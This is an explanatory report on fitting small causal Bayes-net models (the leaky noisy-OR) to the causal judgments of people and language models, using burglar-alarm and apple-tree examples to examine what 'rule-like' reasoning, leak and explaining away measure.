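# Rule-like and graded reasoning in language models, and what small fitted models can show about it

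## What it means to reason by rule or by degree

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. To study how these models reason about cause and effect, researchers have borrowed a method from psychology. They ask a model a set of related questions, record its numerical answers, and look for a small formula, with three or four adjustable numbers, that gives the same answers. They then treat the adjusted numbers as a description of how the language model reasons. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) applied this method to more than twenty language models and concluded that most of them reason in a more "rule-like" way than people, who allow more for factors nobody has mentioned.

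A question about a burglar alarm shows the difference. A burglary or an earthquake can set off the alarm. The owner is on holiday and gets a message that it is ringing. There has been no earthquake. On a scale from 0 to 100, how likely is it that there has been a burglary?

One owner answers 100, reasoning that only a burglar or an earthquake sets off the alarm, and there was no earthquake, so it must have been a burglar. A second owner answers 48, because alarms also ring for cats and bad wiring. If the alarm is ringing and there has been an earthquake, both owners think a burglary is much less likely, but the first owner's answer drops from 100 to 10 and the second's only from 48 to 12.

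These numbers come from a small calculation. Suppose both owners put the chance of a burglary during the holiday at 10 in 100, and the chance of an earthquake at the same. The rule-like owner assumes that either event is certain to set off the alarm and that nothing else ever does. The graded owner assumes that either event sets it off 80 times in 100, and that something unmentioned sets it off 10 times in 100. Everything else follows:

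| What the owner knows | What the owner estimates | Rule-like answer | Graded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No burglary, no earthquake | Alarm rings | 0 | 10 |
| Burglary, no earthquake | Alarm rings | 100 | 82 |
| Alarm rings, no news of an earthquake | Burglary | 53 | 35 |
| Alarm rings, no earthquake | Burglary | 100 | 48 |
| Alarm rings, earthquake | Burglary | 10 | 12 |
| Earthquake, no news of the alarm | Burglary | 10 | 10 |

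The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Reasoning* credits the example to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose home in Los Angeles explains why it includes earthquakes.

### The parts of the causal model

Both columns of the table are based on a causal Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. It lets us compute the probability of any variable given what is known about the others. In the alarm diagram, arrows run from two causes to a single effect, a shape researchers call a collider.

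The calculation uses three kinds of number. The prior is the probability of a cause before anyone has observed anything (10 in 100 for both owners). The causal strength is the probability that a cause, when present, produces the effect by itself. The leak is the probability that the effect occurs when neither stated cause is present, and it covers causes the story left out, such as the cats and the wiring. The rule-like owner has causal strengths of 1 and a leak of 0.

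Two patterns in the answers matter for the rest of this report. The first is explaining away, the drop in belief in a burglary when the alarm is ringing and the owner learns of an earthquake. Belief drops because the earthquake offers another explanation for the alarm. The graded owner ends up at 12 rather than 10 because the earthquake might not have triggered the alarm, so the ringing is still slight evidence of a burglary. The lecture notes for Stanford CS221, a university course on artificial intelligence, include a tempting wrong answer, that news of an earthquake should change nothing because burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated. That would be right if the owner had heard nothing about the alarm.

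The other pattern, shown in the last row of the table, is the independence of the causes. If the owner has no news of the alarm, an earthquake should not change the owner's estimate of the chance of a burglary. If it does, the owner commits an independence violation. Not all causes are independent, however. A lawn sprinkler on a fixed timer runs regardless of the rain, but if the sprinkler switches itself off in wet weather, it would be a mistake to treat the two as unrelated.

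Judea Pearl and Stuart Russell, in *Bayesian Networks*, stress that these diagrams are "direct representations of the world, not of reasoning processes". The arrow from earthquake to alarm stands for the shaking that trips the sensor, not for a step in anyone's thinking. The alarm's owner often reasons in the opposite direction, from the alarm back to its causes. So when a causal Bayes net reproduces someone's answers, it most directly describes the world that the person seems to have assumed.

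### Four things "rule-like" can mean

Extreme answers, near 0 or 100, are the most visible sign of reasoning by rule, but an unreliable one. The rule-like owner gives several, but also answers 53 when the alarm rings and there is no news of an earthquake, since either cause could have set it off. Someone who is just guessing boldly can also give a string of 0s and 100s.

Reasoning by rule can also mean treating what has been stated as all there is, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. A traveller who finds no 3 a.m. train in the timetable can conclude that none runs, because timetables are meant to be complete. A birdwatcher who finds no owl on a list of birds seen in a wood should not conclude that the wood has no owls, because that list may be incomplete and needs an open-world reading. For the alarm, a closed world means a leak near 0. The rule-like owner also assumes that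 each stated cause is sufficient, with a strength near 1. These two assumptions are separate, though they often share one name. An owner might believe, for example, that an old alarm misses half of all burglaries but never rings without a cause.

Whether to read a story as closed or open depends partly on what its teller meant. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke, 2021) discusses someone who says that a conference will meet in person again if the pandemic ends. A listener who accepts this will expect an in-person conference after the pandemic, because that follows from the meaning of the words. Whether the listener also expects no such conference if the pandemic continues depends on what else the listener believes. "Burglaries set off the alarm" is a slightly different kind of sentence, but it also leaves open whether anything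 else sets off the alarm. A very low leak may therefore reflect how a language model understood the question, and be little evidence of how it reasoned from there.

Dettki and colleagues never specify in their prompts whether unmentioned causes should count, and they accept that this could explain part of the difference between people and language models. *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models* (Dettki, 2025), an earlier master's thesis on the same questions, prints one prompt in full. The prompt introduces the causes with the words "Assume you live in a world that works like this", and a reader could reasonably take what follows as a complete description.

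"Rule-like" can also mean consistent across related questions. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 70 should put the chance of no rain at 30. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe tests of this kind on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Its estimates for an event and its opposite systematically failed to add up to 100. People's estimates fail in much the same way. GPT-4's answers also shifted when the experimenters repeated the same question, most of all for events of middling probability. Consistency is independent of being extreme or closed-world, since the graded owner's six answers fit together exactly as well as the rule-like owner's.

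Finally, a rule-like reasoner may be one who extends a rule to new cases instead of judging them by their resemblance to old ones. Ku and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 failed to do this. Asked to count the letters in a list, it was correct 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in ordinary text. Anyone who applies the rule for counting does about equally well on both. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) examines the same issue by comparing people and language models on everyday causal scenarios.

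In practice, the four do not always occur together. A student who has memorised a hundred solved alarm puzzles, and who copies the answer from whichever looks most similar, could give closed-world answers throughout without applying any rule about causes. The 48 undergraduates with whom Dettki compared the language models gave graded answers, yet a single causal model predicted those answers very well, including answers to questions left out of the fitting. Their answers were therefore consistent without being closed-world. Dettki does not separate these properties when summarising the results, and explains "more deterministic than humans" as giving the same pattern of answers across items and relying less on surface associations.

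The fitted-model studies mainly measure the closed-world reading and the assumption that stated causes suffice. Their index of rule-likeness is the average causal strength minus the leak. They score consistency separately, and the index does not count extreme answers as such. Fitting a formula to one set of answers cannot show whether the language model would carry a rule over to unfamiliar material; testing that requires changing the material.

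### Why "probabilistic" is a poor opposite

In the thesis, Dettki sorts language models into a deterministic, rule-following group and a "probabilistic, association-heavy" one. Rule-like reasoning can obey probability theory as fully as graded reasoning can. Both columns of the alarm table obey it, and the rule-like column comes from the same calculation with 1s and 0s put in. Pearl and Russell allow for this case. They observe that in everyday life people accept some statements as true for all practical purposes and withdraw them if need be, and that a Bayes net can represent such beliefs with probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1.

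Answers near the middle of the scale don't show that someone has thought carefully about uncertainty. A person could answer 50 to every question without reading any of them. A causal Bayes net reproduces these answers perfectly if its priors and leak are 50 in 100 and its causes have zero strength. This person's index is −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, which the thesis counts as more probabilistic than the undergraduates. Another person might treat burglaries, earthquakes and alarms as general signs of trouble, so that news of any one makes the others seem likelier. This person's answers may also be near the middle of the scale, but they violate independence and reverse explaining away. The 2026 paper keeps the index under a new name and describes its low end as an allowance for unmentioned factors. That description is closer to what the index measures, but it would still apply to the person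 who always answers 50, who has made no such allowance.

A language model can be rule-like in Dettki and colleagues' sense whether or not it contains if-then rules. Older AI programs often consisted of such rules, and Pearl and Russell single out explaining away as especially hard to handle naturally in those programs and in neural networks. Yet the rule-like owner explains away more strongly than the graded one, and most of the language models that Dettki and colleagues tested explain away more strongly than people do.

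### Surrogate models and compression

The small causal model in these studies is a surrogate model, a readable model fitted to a larger system's answers to summarise them. When it reproduces many answers from a few numbers, it compresses them. (Engineers also speak of compressing a neural network, but they mean shrinking it so that it takes less computation to run. Here the network stays as it is.) In the alarm table, three numbers generate six answers per column. Six unrelated answers would have needed six numbers, so successful compression shows that the answers are related in the way the small model allows.

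Psychologists fitted small models to people's judgments long before anyone did so with machines. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, recount how Hammond pioneered the study of how clinicians weigh information, which led to a line of research called "policy capturing". Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, fitted weighted sums to individual judges' ratings. One judge had rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, and a weighted sum of the nine correlated at 0.948 with the ratings. Another, a psychologist who rated sociability from personality-test scores, described a method in which some scores mattered only in pairs and others only at the extremes. A model that Hoffman built to that description matched the psychologist's ratings slightly less well than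 a weighted sum did (0.88 against 0.91).

Hoffman thought that even a formula that predicted the psychologist's judgments perfectly would not establish that the psychologist was adding things up. One formula might add X and Y, while another takes the square root of X² + 2XY + Y². For positive numbers the two always give the same result, so no list of judgments could show which one a judge was using. Hoffman's term "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy, where two crystals, such as calcite and aragonite, can have the same chemical formula but different structures.

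In the mid-1990s, the computer scientists Craven and Shavlik applied a similar method to neural networks. Their paper, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describes a program that queries a network and builds a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to imitate its classifications. They measured the tree's accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer, and its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the network. Fidelity ranged from about 86% to 96% across four data sets. On one of them, a set of heart-disease records, fidelity was 94.1%, and the tree was right in 81.8% of cases, compared with 84.5% for the network. In *Man vs Model of Man*, by contrast, models fitted to clinicians' diagnoses were generally more valid than the clinicians themselves. For the collider questions, only fidelity can be measured, because the stories never state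 the priors or causal strengths needed to calculate a correct answer.

Craven and Shavlik's program needs no access to the inside of the system, which they rightly count as a strength for their purpose. They point out that it could extract a tree from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which works by comparing each new case with stored ones. That should worry anyone who wants to learn how a system reasons, because the tree would be a tidy set of tests, possibly with high fidelity, even though the classifier only compares cases by resemblance.

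### What is computed, how, and in what

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing any system that processes information, and Ku and colleagues apply them to language models. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves. A cash register, Marr's own example, does arithmetic, which is why the order of the items does not affect the total. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure. A register might add column by column or count up one penny at a time. The implementation level concerns the machinery that carries out the procedure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates this with a single procedure that can be run as Python code on a MacBook, as C++ on a PC, or by a person sorting index cards.

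The same three levels apply to the example of the ringing alarm and the earthquake. The rule-like owner computes a number, 10, from the evidence. The procedure could be to work out the probability of every combination of burglary, earthquake and alarm and then divide, to think "the earthquake explains it" and fall back on the usual burglary rate, or to remember the answer to a similar puzzle. The machinery is the owner's brain or, in a language model, the network's weights and units.

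Ku and colleagues place Bayesian models at the computational level and argue that these models help even when a system only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because its departures from the model show what still needs explaining. Dettki and colleagues take the same position when they call their fitted nets "computational-level targets". But they also write of "reasoning strategies", and their introduction puts the question of whether a causal Bayes net explains the answers under "Mechanism". Both terms describe a procedure, or how a system arrives at an answer, and a fitted causal strength of 1 with a leak of 0 is compatible with all three ways of arriving at 10.

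## How a small causal model is fitted to judgments

The alarm owners' answers all came from one formula for how causes combine to produce an effect. Dettki and colleagues fit the same formula to the answers of people and language models. Write C1 and C2 for the two causes and E for the effect, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. If b is the leak, and m1 and m2 are the strengths of the two causes, then

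P(E=1 | C1, C2) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)^C1 (1 − m2)^C2

The upright bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of the effect given the state of the causes. The right side is 1 minus the probability that the effect does not occur, which requires every possible cause to fail to produce it. The unmentioned causes fail with probability 1 − b, the first cause with probability 1 − m1 and the second with probability 1 − m2. They fail independently, so these probabilities multiply. An absent cause has an exponent of 0, which makes its factor 1, so it drops out. For the graded alarm owner, with a leak of 0.1 and strengths of 0.8, a burglary without an earthquake leaves the alarm silent with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so it rings with probability 0.82.

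The formula is called the leaky noisy-OR. "OR" means that either cause can be enough to produce the effect, "noisy" means that a cause may fail to produce it, and "leaky" means that the effect can occur without either cause.

### Where the formula comes from

The model is based on a psychological theory of how people judge the strength of a cause from what they observe. *From Covariation to Causation* (Cheng, 1997) introduces the problem with a visit to the doctor. Cheng suspected a food allergy, so the doctor scratched a grid on Cheng's back and put a different food on each scratch. Hives appeared on every scratch, including those with no food, because Cheng was allergic to being scratched. Although hives were equally common with and without food, the doctor did not conclude that the foods were harmless, because the scratches would have hidden any effect the foods had.

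Cheng's explanation is that people look past the observed frequencies to something they cannot observe, the power of a cause, which is the same quantity as causal strength. The theory divides the possible sources of an effect into the candidate cause and everything else. It assumes that the two produce the effect independently, and that the power of each does not depend on how often it occurs. Glymour (2013), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, showed that these assumptions amount to a Bayes net with a noisy-OR. If the candidate cause occurs independently of the others, Cheng's equation for its power is

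m = [P(E=1 | C=1) − P(E=1 | C=0)] / [1 − P(E=1 | C=0)]

The formula gives the share of cases in which the cause brings about the effect, counting only cases where the effect would not have happened anyway. In Cheng's example of the back, there were no such cases, so the formula divides zero by zero. An undefined result is right here, because the test could not have shown anything.

Cheng's theory works out causal strengths from frequencies. The language-model studies provide no frequencies, and instead look for the strengths that would have produced a given set of answers. Cheng claimed only that people follow a qualitative version of the theory's arithmetic, and placed the theory at Marr's computational level. The theory therefore gives good reason to read m as a judgment of causal strength, but not as a step in anyone's calculation.

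The leak was added for a more practical reason, which is that no network lists every cause. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) describes building a network to diagnose root damage in apple trees from a plant pathologist's judgments, with a base rate for "all other causes". One part of the network covered late-season growth, which makes trees vulnerable to cold. The expert put the probability of late growth at 0.1 with none of the listed causes present, 0.6 after a warm autumn, 0.8 after late pruning, and 0.9 after both. Given the first three numbers, the formula predicts 0.91 for the last. With late fertilising as a third cause, the full set had eight probabilities, and Henrion found that the formula could closely reproduce all eight from four numbers.

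The orchard example also shows why a causal strength differs from the probability of the effect given the cause. After a warm autumn the probability of late growth is 0.6, but some of those trees would have grown late anyway. The strength of a warm autumn is therefore (0.6 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.56. The leak combines how often the other causes occur with how reliably they work, and we cannot separate the two from the answers alone. A leak of 0.1 could represent a rare cause that always produces late growth or a common cause that seldom produces it.

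### Eleven questions about two causes

Dettki and colleagues took their eleven questions from an experiment by the psychologists Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann. The original stories are about economies, societies and the weather, but the apple tree works as well for deriving the predictions. Let C1 be late pruning, C2 a warm autumn and E late growth. Two growers each give both causes a prior probability of 0.5. The rule-like grower has a leak of 0 and strengths of 1. The graded grower has a leak of 0.3 and strengths of 0.6. The answers in the table and the other worked numbers below are calculated from the formula and are not anyone's judgments.

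| Group | What the grower knows | What the grower estimates | Rule-like | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect | No late pruning, no warm autumn | Late growth | 0 | 0.30 |
| | No late pruning, warm autumn | Late growth | 1 | 0.72 |
| | Late pruning, warm autumn | Late growth | 1 | 0.89 |
| One cause from the other | Warm autumn | Late pruning | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | No warm autumn | Late pruning | 0.50 | 0.50 |
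| Effect present | Late growth, warm autumn | Late pruning | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| | Late growth, no news of the autumn | Late pruning | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| | Late growth, no warm autumn | Late pruning | 1 | 0.71 |
| Effect absent | No late growth, warm autumn | Late pruning | 0 | 0.29 |
| | No late growth, no news of the autumn | Late pruning | 0 | 0.29 |
| | No late growth, no warm autumn | Late pruning | 0 | 0.29 |

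We can answer the questions about predicting the effect with the formula alone. With both causes present, the probability that the graded grower's tree does not grow late is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.112, so the probability that it does is 0.888.

The other groups need Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence given a cause into the probability of the cause given the evidence. The calculation is simplest for the two questions that ask about one cause given the other. The probability of late pruning given a warm autumn is the probability of both divided by the probability of a warm autumn. The causes are independent, so this is (0.5 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5, which equals the prior. The probability is also 0.5 if the autumn was not warm. The two answers are equal whatever the strengths and the leak, so the formula can never produce an independence violation.

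When the effect is present, it helps to count trees. Suppose 1,000 trees go through a warm autumn. The graded grower expects late pruning for 500 of them, of which 444 will grow late (500 × 0.888). Of the other 500, 360 will grow late (500 × 0.72). That makes 804 late-growing trees, and 444 of them had late pruning, or 0.552. In algebra,

P(C1=1 | E=1, C2=1) = p × e11 / [p × e11 + (1 − p) × e01]

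where p is the prior, e11 is the probability of the effect with both causes present, and e01 is its probability with only C2 present. After an autumn that was not warm, the corresponding counts are 360 and 150, and the answer is 360/510, or 0.706.

Explaining away is the difference between these two answers, 0.706 − 0.552 = 0.15. For the rule-like grower it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. Dettki and colleagues measure it this way, comparing a case where the other cause is known to be absent with one where it is known to be present. Dettki's thesis also gives a second definition, which replaces the first case with one where nothing is known about the other cause. By that definition the rule-like grower scores 0.17 and the graded grower 0.06, so figures for explaining away are comparable only if they use the same definition. All those below use the first.

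Under this formula, explaining away always occurs if both causes have some strength and the leak is below 1. Explaining away requires e10 × e01 to be greater than e00 × e11, where e10 is the probability of the effect with only C1 present and e00 is its probability with neither cause present. The first product minus the second is exactly (1 − b) × m1 × m2, which is positive under those conditions. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (2013) notes that the result holds with or without a leak.

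Other ways of combining causes can reverse explaining away, so that learning of one cause makes the other more likely. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of a fire that needs both flammable material and a spark. Someone who sees smoke and then learns of a spark should become more confident that there was flammable material. A person who thought both causes in a story were necessary would reason this way, and no setting of the noisy-OR could match their answers. To prevent this reading, the prompts state that each cause can bring about the effect independently.

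When the effect is absent, the two causes stop competing. The probability that the effect fails to occur is a simple product, (1 − b)(1 − m1)^C1 (1 − m2)^C2. In Bayes' rule the factors for the leak and for C2 appear above and below the line, and cancel. What remains is

P(C1=1 | E=0) = p(1 − m1) / [p(1 − m1) + (1 − p)]

and this is the same whether C2 is present, absent or unknown. For the graded grower it is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. A tree that did not grow late is evidence against late pruning, but once the grower knows this, news of the autumn adds nothing.

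Agosta (2013), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" Node Distributions, a Property of "Noisy-Or" Models*, uses cats to illustrate the contrast. If there are paw prints in a house, learning that the household owns a Persian makes it less likely that there is also a tabby. If a thorough search finds no prints, a visitor may doubt that there are any cats, but learning about one cat would not change the visitor's estimate for the other. Agosta also proved that if two causes that both matter remain independent when the effect is absent, they must be dependent when it is present.

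The rule-like grower believes that a warm autumn always causes late growth. A question about a warm autumn without late growth is therefore about something this grower believes cannot happen, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The 0 in the table is the value the answer approaches as the strengths approach 1.

### Finding the best numbers

Fitting estimates the prior, leak and strengths from a row of answers. Dettki's thesis describes the procedure in the most detail. For each language model and each style of prompt, it pools the answers across the cover stories, since the stories made no statistically significant difference, and divides them by 100 so that they run from 0 to 1. A program then guesses initial values for the prior, leak and strengths, computes the eleven predictions, and measures how far they are from the answers. It keeps adjusting the values to reduce the total error.

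Suppose a grower puts the chance of late pruning at 0.70 after a warm autumn and 0.50 otherwise. The formula has to predict the same probability, p, for both. If these were the only two questions, the best fit would be p = 0.60, which is wrong by 0.10 each time. The formula has no number for this difference, called an independence violation, so the program treats it as error. Dettki and colleagues therefore measure independence violations and explaining away directly from the raw answers. They have no such measure for the three questions where the effect is absent, so if a person wrongly let one cause affect the other there, the only sign would be a slightly worse fit.

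In the thesis, Dettki considers two ways of adding up the errors. One is half the squared error, which counts a miss of 0.2 four times as much as a miss of 0.1. The other is the Huber loss, which is designed to keep a few outlying answers from dominating the fit. It equals half the squared error up to a threshold and grows only linearly beyond it. Dettki reports that the Huber loss often made the fitting more stable. But the threshold was 1, and predictions and answers both lie between 0 and 1, so no miss can exceed it. The two losses are therefore identical for these data, and any difference in stability must have come from something else, such as the starting points.

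The fitting program improves its guess in small steps, so it can get stuck at a set of numbers that no small change improves, even though a better set exists elsewhere. It therefore restarts several times from random guesses and keeps the result with the smallest error. A mathematical transformation keeps every number strictly between 0 and 1, so a fitted strength can come extremely close to 1 without reaching it.

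There are two versions of the model. The three-number version has one prior, one leak and one strength for both causes, and the four-number version allows the strengths to differ. Both assume that the two causes are equally probable beforehand. That sounds restrictive, but the prior of C2 affects only one of the eleven predictions, for the case where the effect is present and there is no news of C2. In the other questions about C1, C2 is either known or cancels out. (An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), also fitted three- and four-number versions, but with a logistic formula in place of the noisy-OR.)

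A version with more parameters will always fit at least as well, so choosing between the two requires another criterion. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a short workshop paper, uses the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. The thesis chooses the version that better predicts the answers to questions left out of the fitting.

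### Predicting a question left out

To test the model on answers it has not yet been fitted to, the program leaves out one question, fits the model to the other ten, and predicts the missing answer. It does this eleven times, leaving out a different question each time, and then scores the predictions together:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses) / (sum of squared distances of the answers from their average)

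A held-out R² of 1 means every prediction was perfect. A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than always giving the average answer, and a negative score means they were worse. The graded grower would score 1, because all eleven answers depend on three numbers, and any ten of the answers are enough to recover them.

Some of these tests are easier than others. The formula gives the same answer to all three questions where the effect is absent, so when the program leaves one out, the other two still show what its answer should be. The formula also gives the same answer to both questions about one cause given the other. For a person whose answers respect these equalities, five of the eleven tests are therefore close to repeats. Only one question is directly about how often the effect occurs with neither cause present, so to predict that answer the program must work out the leak from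 the answers to other questions. The thesis uses held-out R² both to choose between the two versions and to report how well the chosen version predicts, which makes the reported scores slightly too high.

R² also depends on how widely the answers are spread. Suppose every held-out prediction misses by 0.10. By the formula above, R² would be 0.94 for the rule-like grower, whose answers run from 0 to 1, but only 0.75 for the graded grower, whose answers bunch nearer the middle. R² is undefined for someone who answers 0.5 to everything, because the answers never differ from their average. A rule-like system can therefore have a higher held-out R² than a graded one even when the model's predictions miss by the same amount for both. The average size of the miss, which Dettki and colleagues also report, does not have this problem.

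### One number for rule-likeness

The full name of the index of rule-likeness is background-adjusted causal strength:

background-adjusted causal strength = (m1 + m2)/2 − b

The rule-like grower scores 1, the graded grower 0.3 and the graded alarm owner 0.7. A high score is not necessarily correct, because some tasks involve unobserved causes, and Dettki points out in the workshop paper that a leak above 0 may be right for those tasks.

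The index is informative near the top of its range. A score of 0.9 requires an average strength of at least 0.9 and a leak of at most 0.1, so the stated causes must be nearly sufficient and the world nearly closed. A score of 0.5 is much less specific, because the leak could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The table compares two growers at the ends of that range, again with priors of 0.5.

| | Leak 0.5, strengths 1 | Leak 0, strengths 0.5 |
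|---|---|---|
| Background-adjusted causal strength | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Late growth, given neither cause | 0.50 | 0 |
| Late growth, given a warm autumn only | 1 | 0.50 |
| Late growth, given both causes | 1 | 0.75 |
| Late pruning, given late growth and no warm autumn | 0.67 | 1 |
| Late pruning, given late growth and a warm autumn | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Late pruning, given no late growth | 0 | 0.33 |
| Explaining away | 0.17 | 0.40 |

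The grower on the left thinks a warm autumn always causes late growth, but assumes an open world in which half of all trees would grow late regardless. The grower on the right assumes a closed world in which only the two stated causes lead to late growth, and thinks each works only half the time. The index gives them the same score, although they disagree on every question in the table, by as much as 0.50.

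A different formula for the index would not solve this. A more natural measure might be how much one cause raises the probability of the effect, which is m × (1 − b) by Cheng's equation. For the graded grower, this is 0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42. But it also gives 0.50 for both growers in the table. The only remedy is to report the strengths and the leak separately, as the thesis does in its appendix.

Explaining away mostly reflects the leak, so it adds little independent evidence of rule-like reasoning. With a leak of 0 and priors of 0.5, explaining away equals 1/(3 − m), where m is the strength of each cause. That is 0.50 when the causes are fully sufficient and 0.40 when they work half the time, and it stays above a third however weak they become. This is because a leak of 0 means nothing else can cause late growth, so late growth without a warm autumn must come from late pruning, even if late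 pruning rarely causes it. Raising the leak has a much larger effect. With strengths of 1, a leak of 0.2 lowers explaining away to a third, and a leak of 0.5 lowers it to 0.17.

Strength matters more once there is any leak. If each cause works only 5 times in 100, explaining away is 0.34 with a leak of 0 but 0.07 with a leak of 0.05, because other causes are now as likely as late pruning to be responsible. Priors also matter, since explaining away for a fully rule-like person equals 1 − p, which is 0.50 for the grower but 0.90 for the alarm owner, who thought burglaries were rare. Strong explaining away therefore suggests that a person or language model gives little weight to unmentioned causes compared with the stated ones, but it does not show that they treat the stated causes as sufficient. Where the formula fits the answers well, a low leak and strong explaining away are largely the same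 finding, even though one comes from the fitted model and the other from the raw answers.

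## Fits to people and language models on the same eleven questions

The human answers all come from one experiment by Rehder and Waldmann (2017). They taught 48 undergraduates at New York University how two causes affect an economy, a society or the weather, and then asked them the eleven questions. In the society story, high urbanization causes high socio-economic mobility because big cities offer many opportunities, and low interest in religion causes it because people without the restraint of religious morality chase wealth. Rehder and Waldmann chose subjects that undergraduates know little about, so that the answers would depend on the causes the students had just learned. For the same reason, they told some students the reverse, for instance that high urbanization causes low mobility. Neither the story nor its direction made a significant difference to the answers.

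The students studied the story and took a test on it. They then answered the questions in random order by moving a slider from 0 to 100, while a diagram of the two causes and the effect stayed on the screen. Since the stories give no priors or strengths, one student could reasonably answer 60 where another answered 95.

On average, the students correctly judged the effect more likely when more causes were present. But they explained away only weakly. When the effect was present, their estimate for one cause was about 10 points lower if the other cause was present than if it was absent. When told nothing about the effect, they also violated independence by judging one cause more likely if the other was present.

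The students' explaining away of ten points is low even by the standard of their other answers. Dettki fitted the leaky noisy-OR to their answers to all eleven questions and got a leak of 0.24, a strength of 0.63 and a prior of 0.53. With these values, the formula predicts explaining away of 19 points. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes a general tendency for people to explain away, but less than the causal structure predicts.

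The students may have shown both weak explaining away and independence violations because they assumed that the two causes tend to occur together. If the presence of one cause makes the other 10 points more likely, and the leak and strength stay the same, explaining away drops from 19 points to 10, which is what the students showed. Weak explaining away is therefore poor evidence that they were thinking of unmentioned causes.

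Such an assumption would not clearly be a mistake, either. According to the instructions, each cause can bring about the effect independently, and Dettki takes this to mean that knowing about one cause should give no information about the other. But high wind and heavy rain can each bring down a tree on its own, and they often occur together. The diagram, which presumably had no arrow between the causes, gave the students a better reason to treat them as unrelated.

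### The first four language models

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki and three co-authors put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini Pro. Each prompt contained a whole story and one question, and asked for only a number. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 0.

The rank correlation between each model's answers and people's was 0.63 for both Claude and GPT-4o, 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and 0.37 for Gemini Pro. A rank correlation is 1 when two sets of answers put the questions in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

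GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude and then people. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, even though the effect was known to be present. They also violated independence more than people did. GPT-4o made a small error in the opposite direction, rating one cause as slightly less likely when the other was present. Claude came closest to treating the causes as independent.

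GPT-4o's average answers covered the whole scale, from 0 to 100, while the students' averages covered only 66 points. The fitted strengths reflect this difference. In the logistic formula, which fitted these answers better than the noisy-OR, the average strength was 1.06 for the students, 2.49 for GPT-4o, 1.74 for Claude, 1.10 for GPT-3.5 and 1.09 for Gemini Pro. So in this first study, only GPT-4o and Claude treated the causes as clearly stronger than the students did.

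Prior knowledge about economies, societies and weather also seemed to affect the models' answers. When the formula allowed the two causes to have different strengths, the strengths differed by at least 0.45 on average for every model, compared with 0.12 for people. The strengths also varied more between versions of the stories for models than for people. The later studies pool the three stories based on a test that compares only the overall distribution of answers. That test could miss this kind of difference, because a story that makes one cause stronger and the other weaker may leave the distribution almost unchanged.

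### More than twenty models

The larger study by Dettki and colleagues uses the noisy-OR throughout, as do the thesis and workshop paper that preceded it. The thesis has the fullest tables, which cover 21 models in 29 settings for direct prompting on the original stories. There are more settings than models because Dettki ran the GPT-5 models at several levels of "reasoning effort", an option that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

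The next table shows the fitted numbers for people and three of the models, with GPT-5 at medium effort. The lower rows show the answers the formula predicts from those numbers, on the 0 to 100 scale.

| | People | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Strength | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Prior | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Background-adjusted causal strength | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
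| Effect, given neither cause | 24 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Effect, given one cause only | 72 | 79 | 89 | 98 |
| Cause, given the effect but not the other cause | 77 | 78 | 96 | 100 |
| Cause, given the effect and the other cause | 58 | 50 | 47 | 49 |
| Cause, given no effect | 29 | 18 | 9 | 2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matches the rule-like reasoner in the earlier examples almost exactly. The priors hardly differ between the columns, so Gemini differs from people mainly in the leak and the strengths.

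By these values, 22 of the 29 settings have a higher index than people and seven have a lower one. Dettki's text gives the human index as about 0.45, while the parameter values in the appendix give 0.39. The discrepancy doesn't affect the count, because no setting falls between 0.37 and 0.50. All 22 settings above people have a lower leak than people, and all but one also have a higher average strength. So for most models, the higher index doesn't come from a low leak making up for weak causes.

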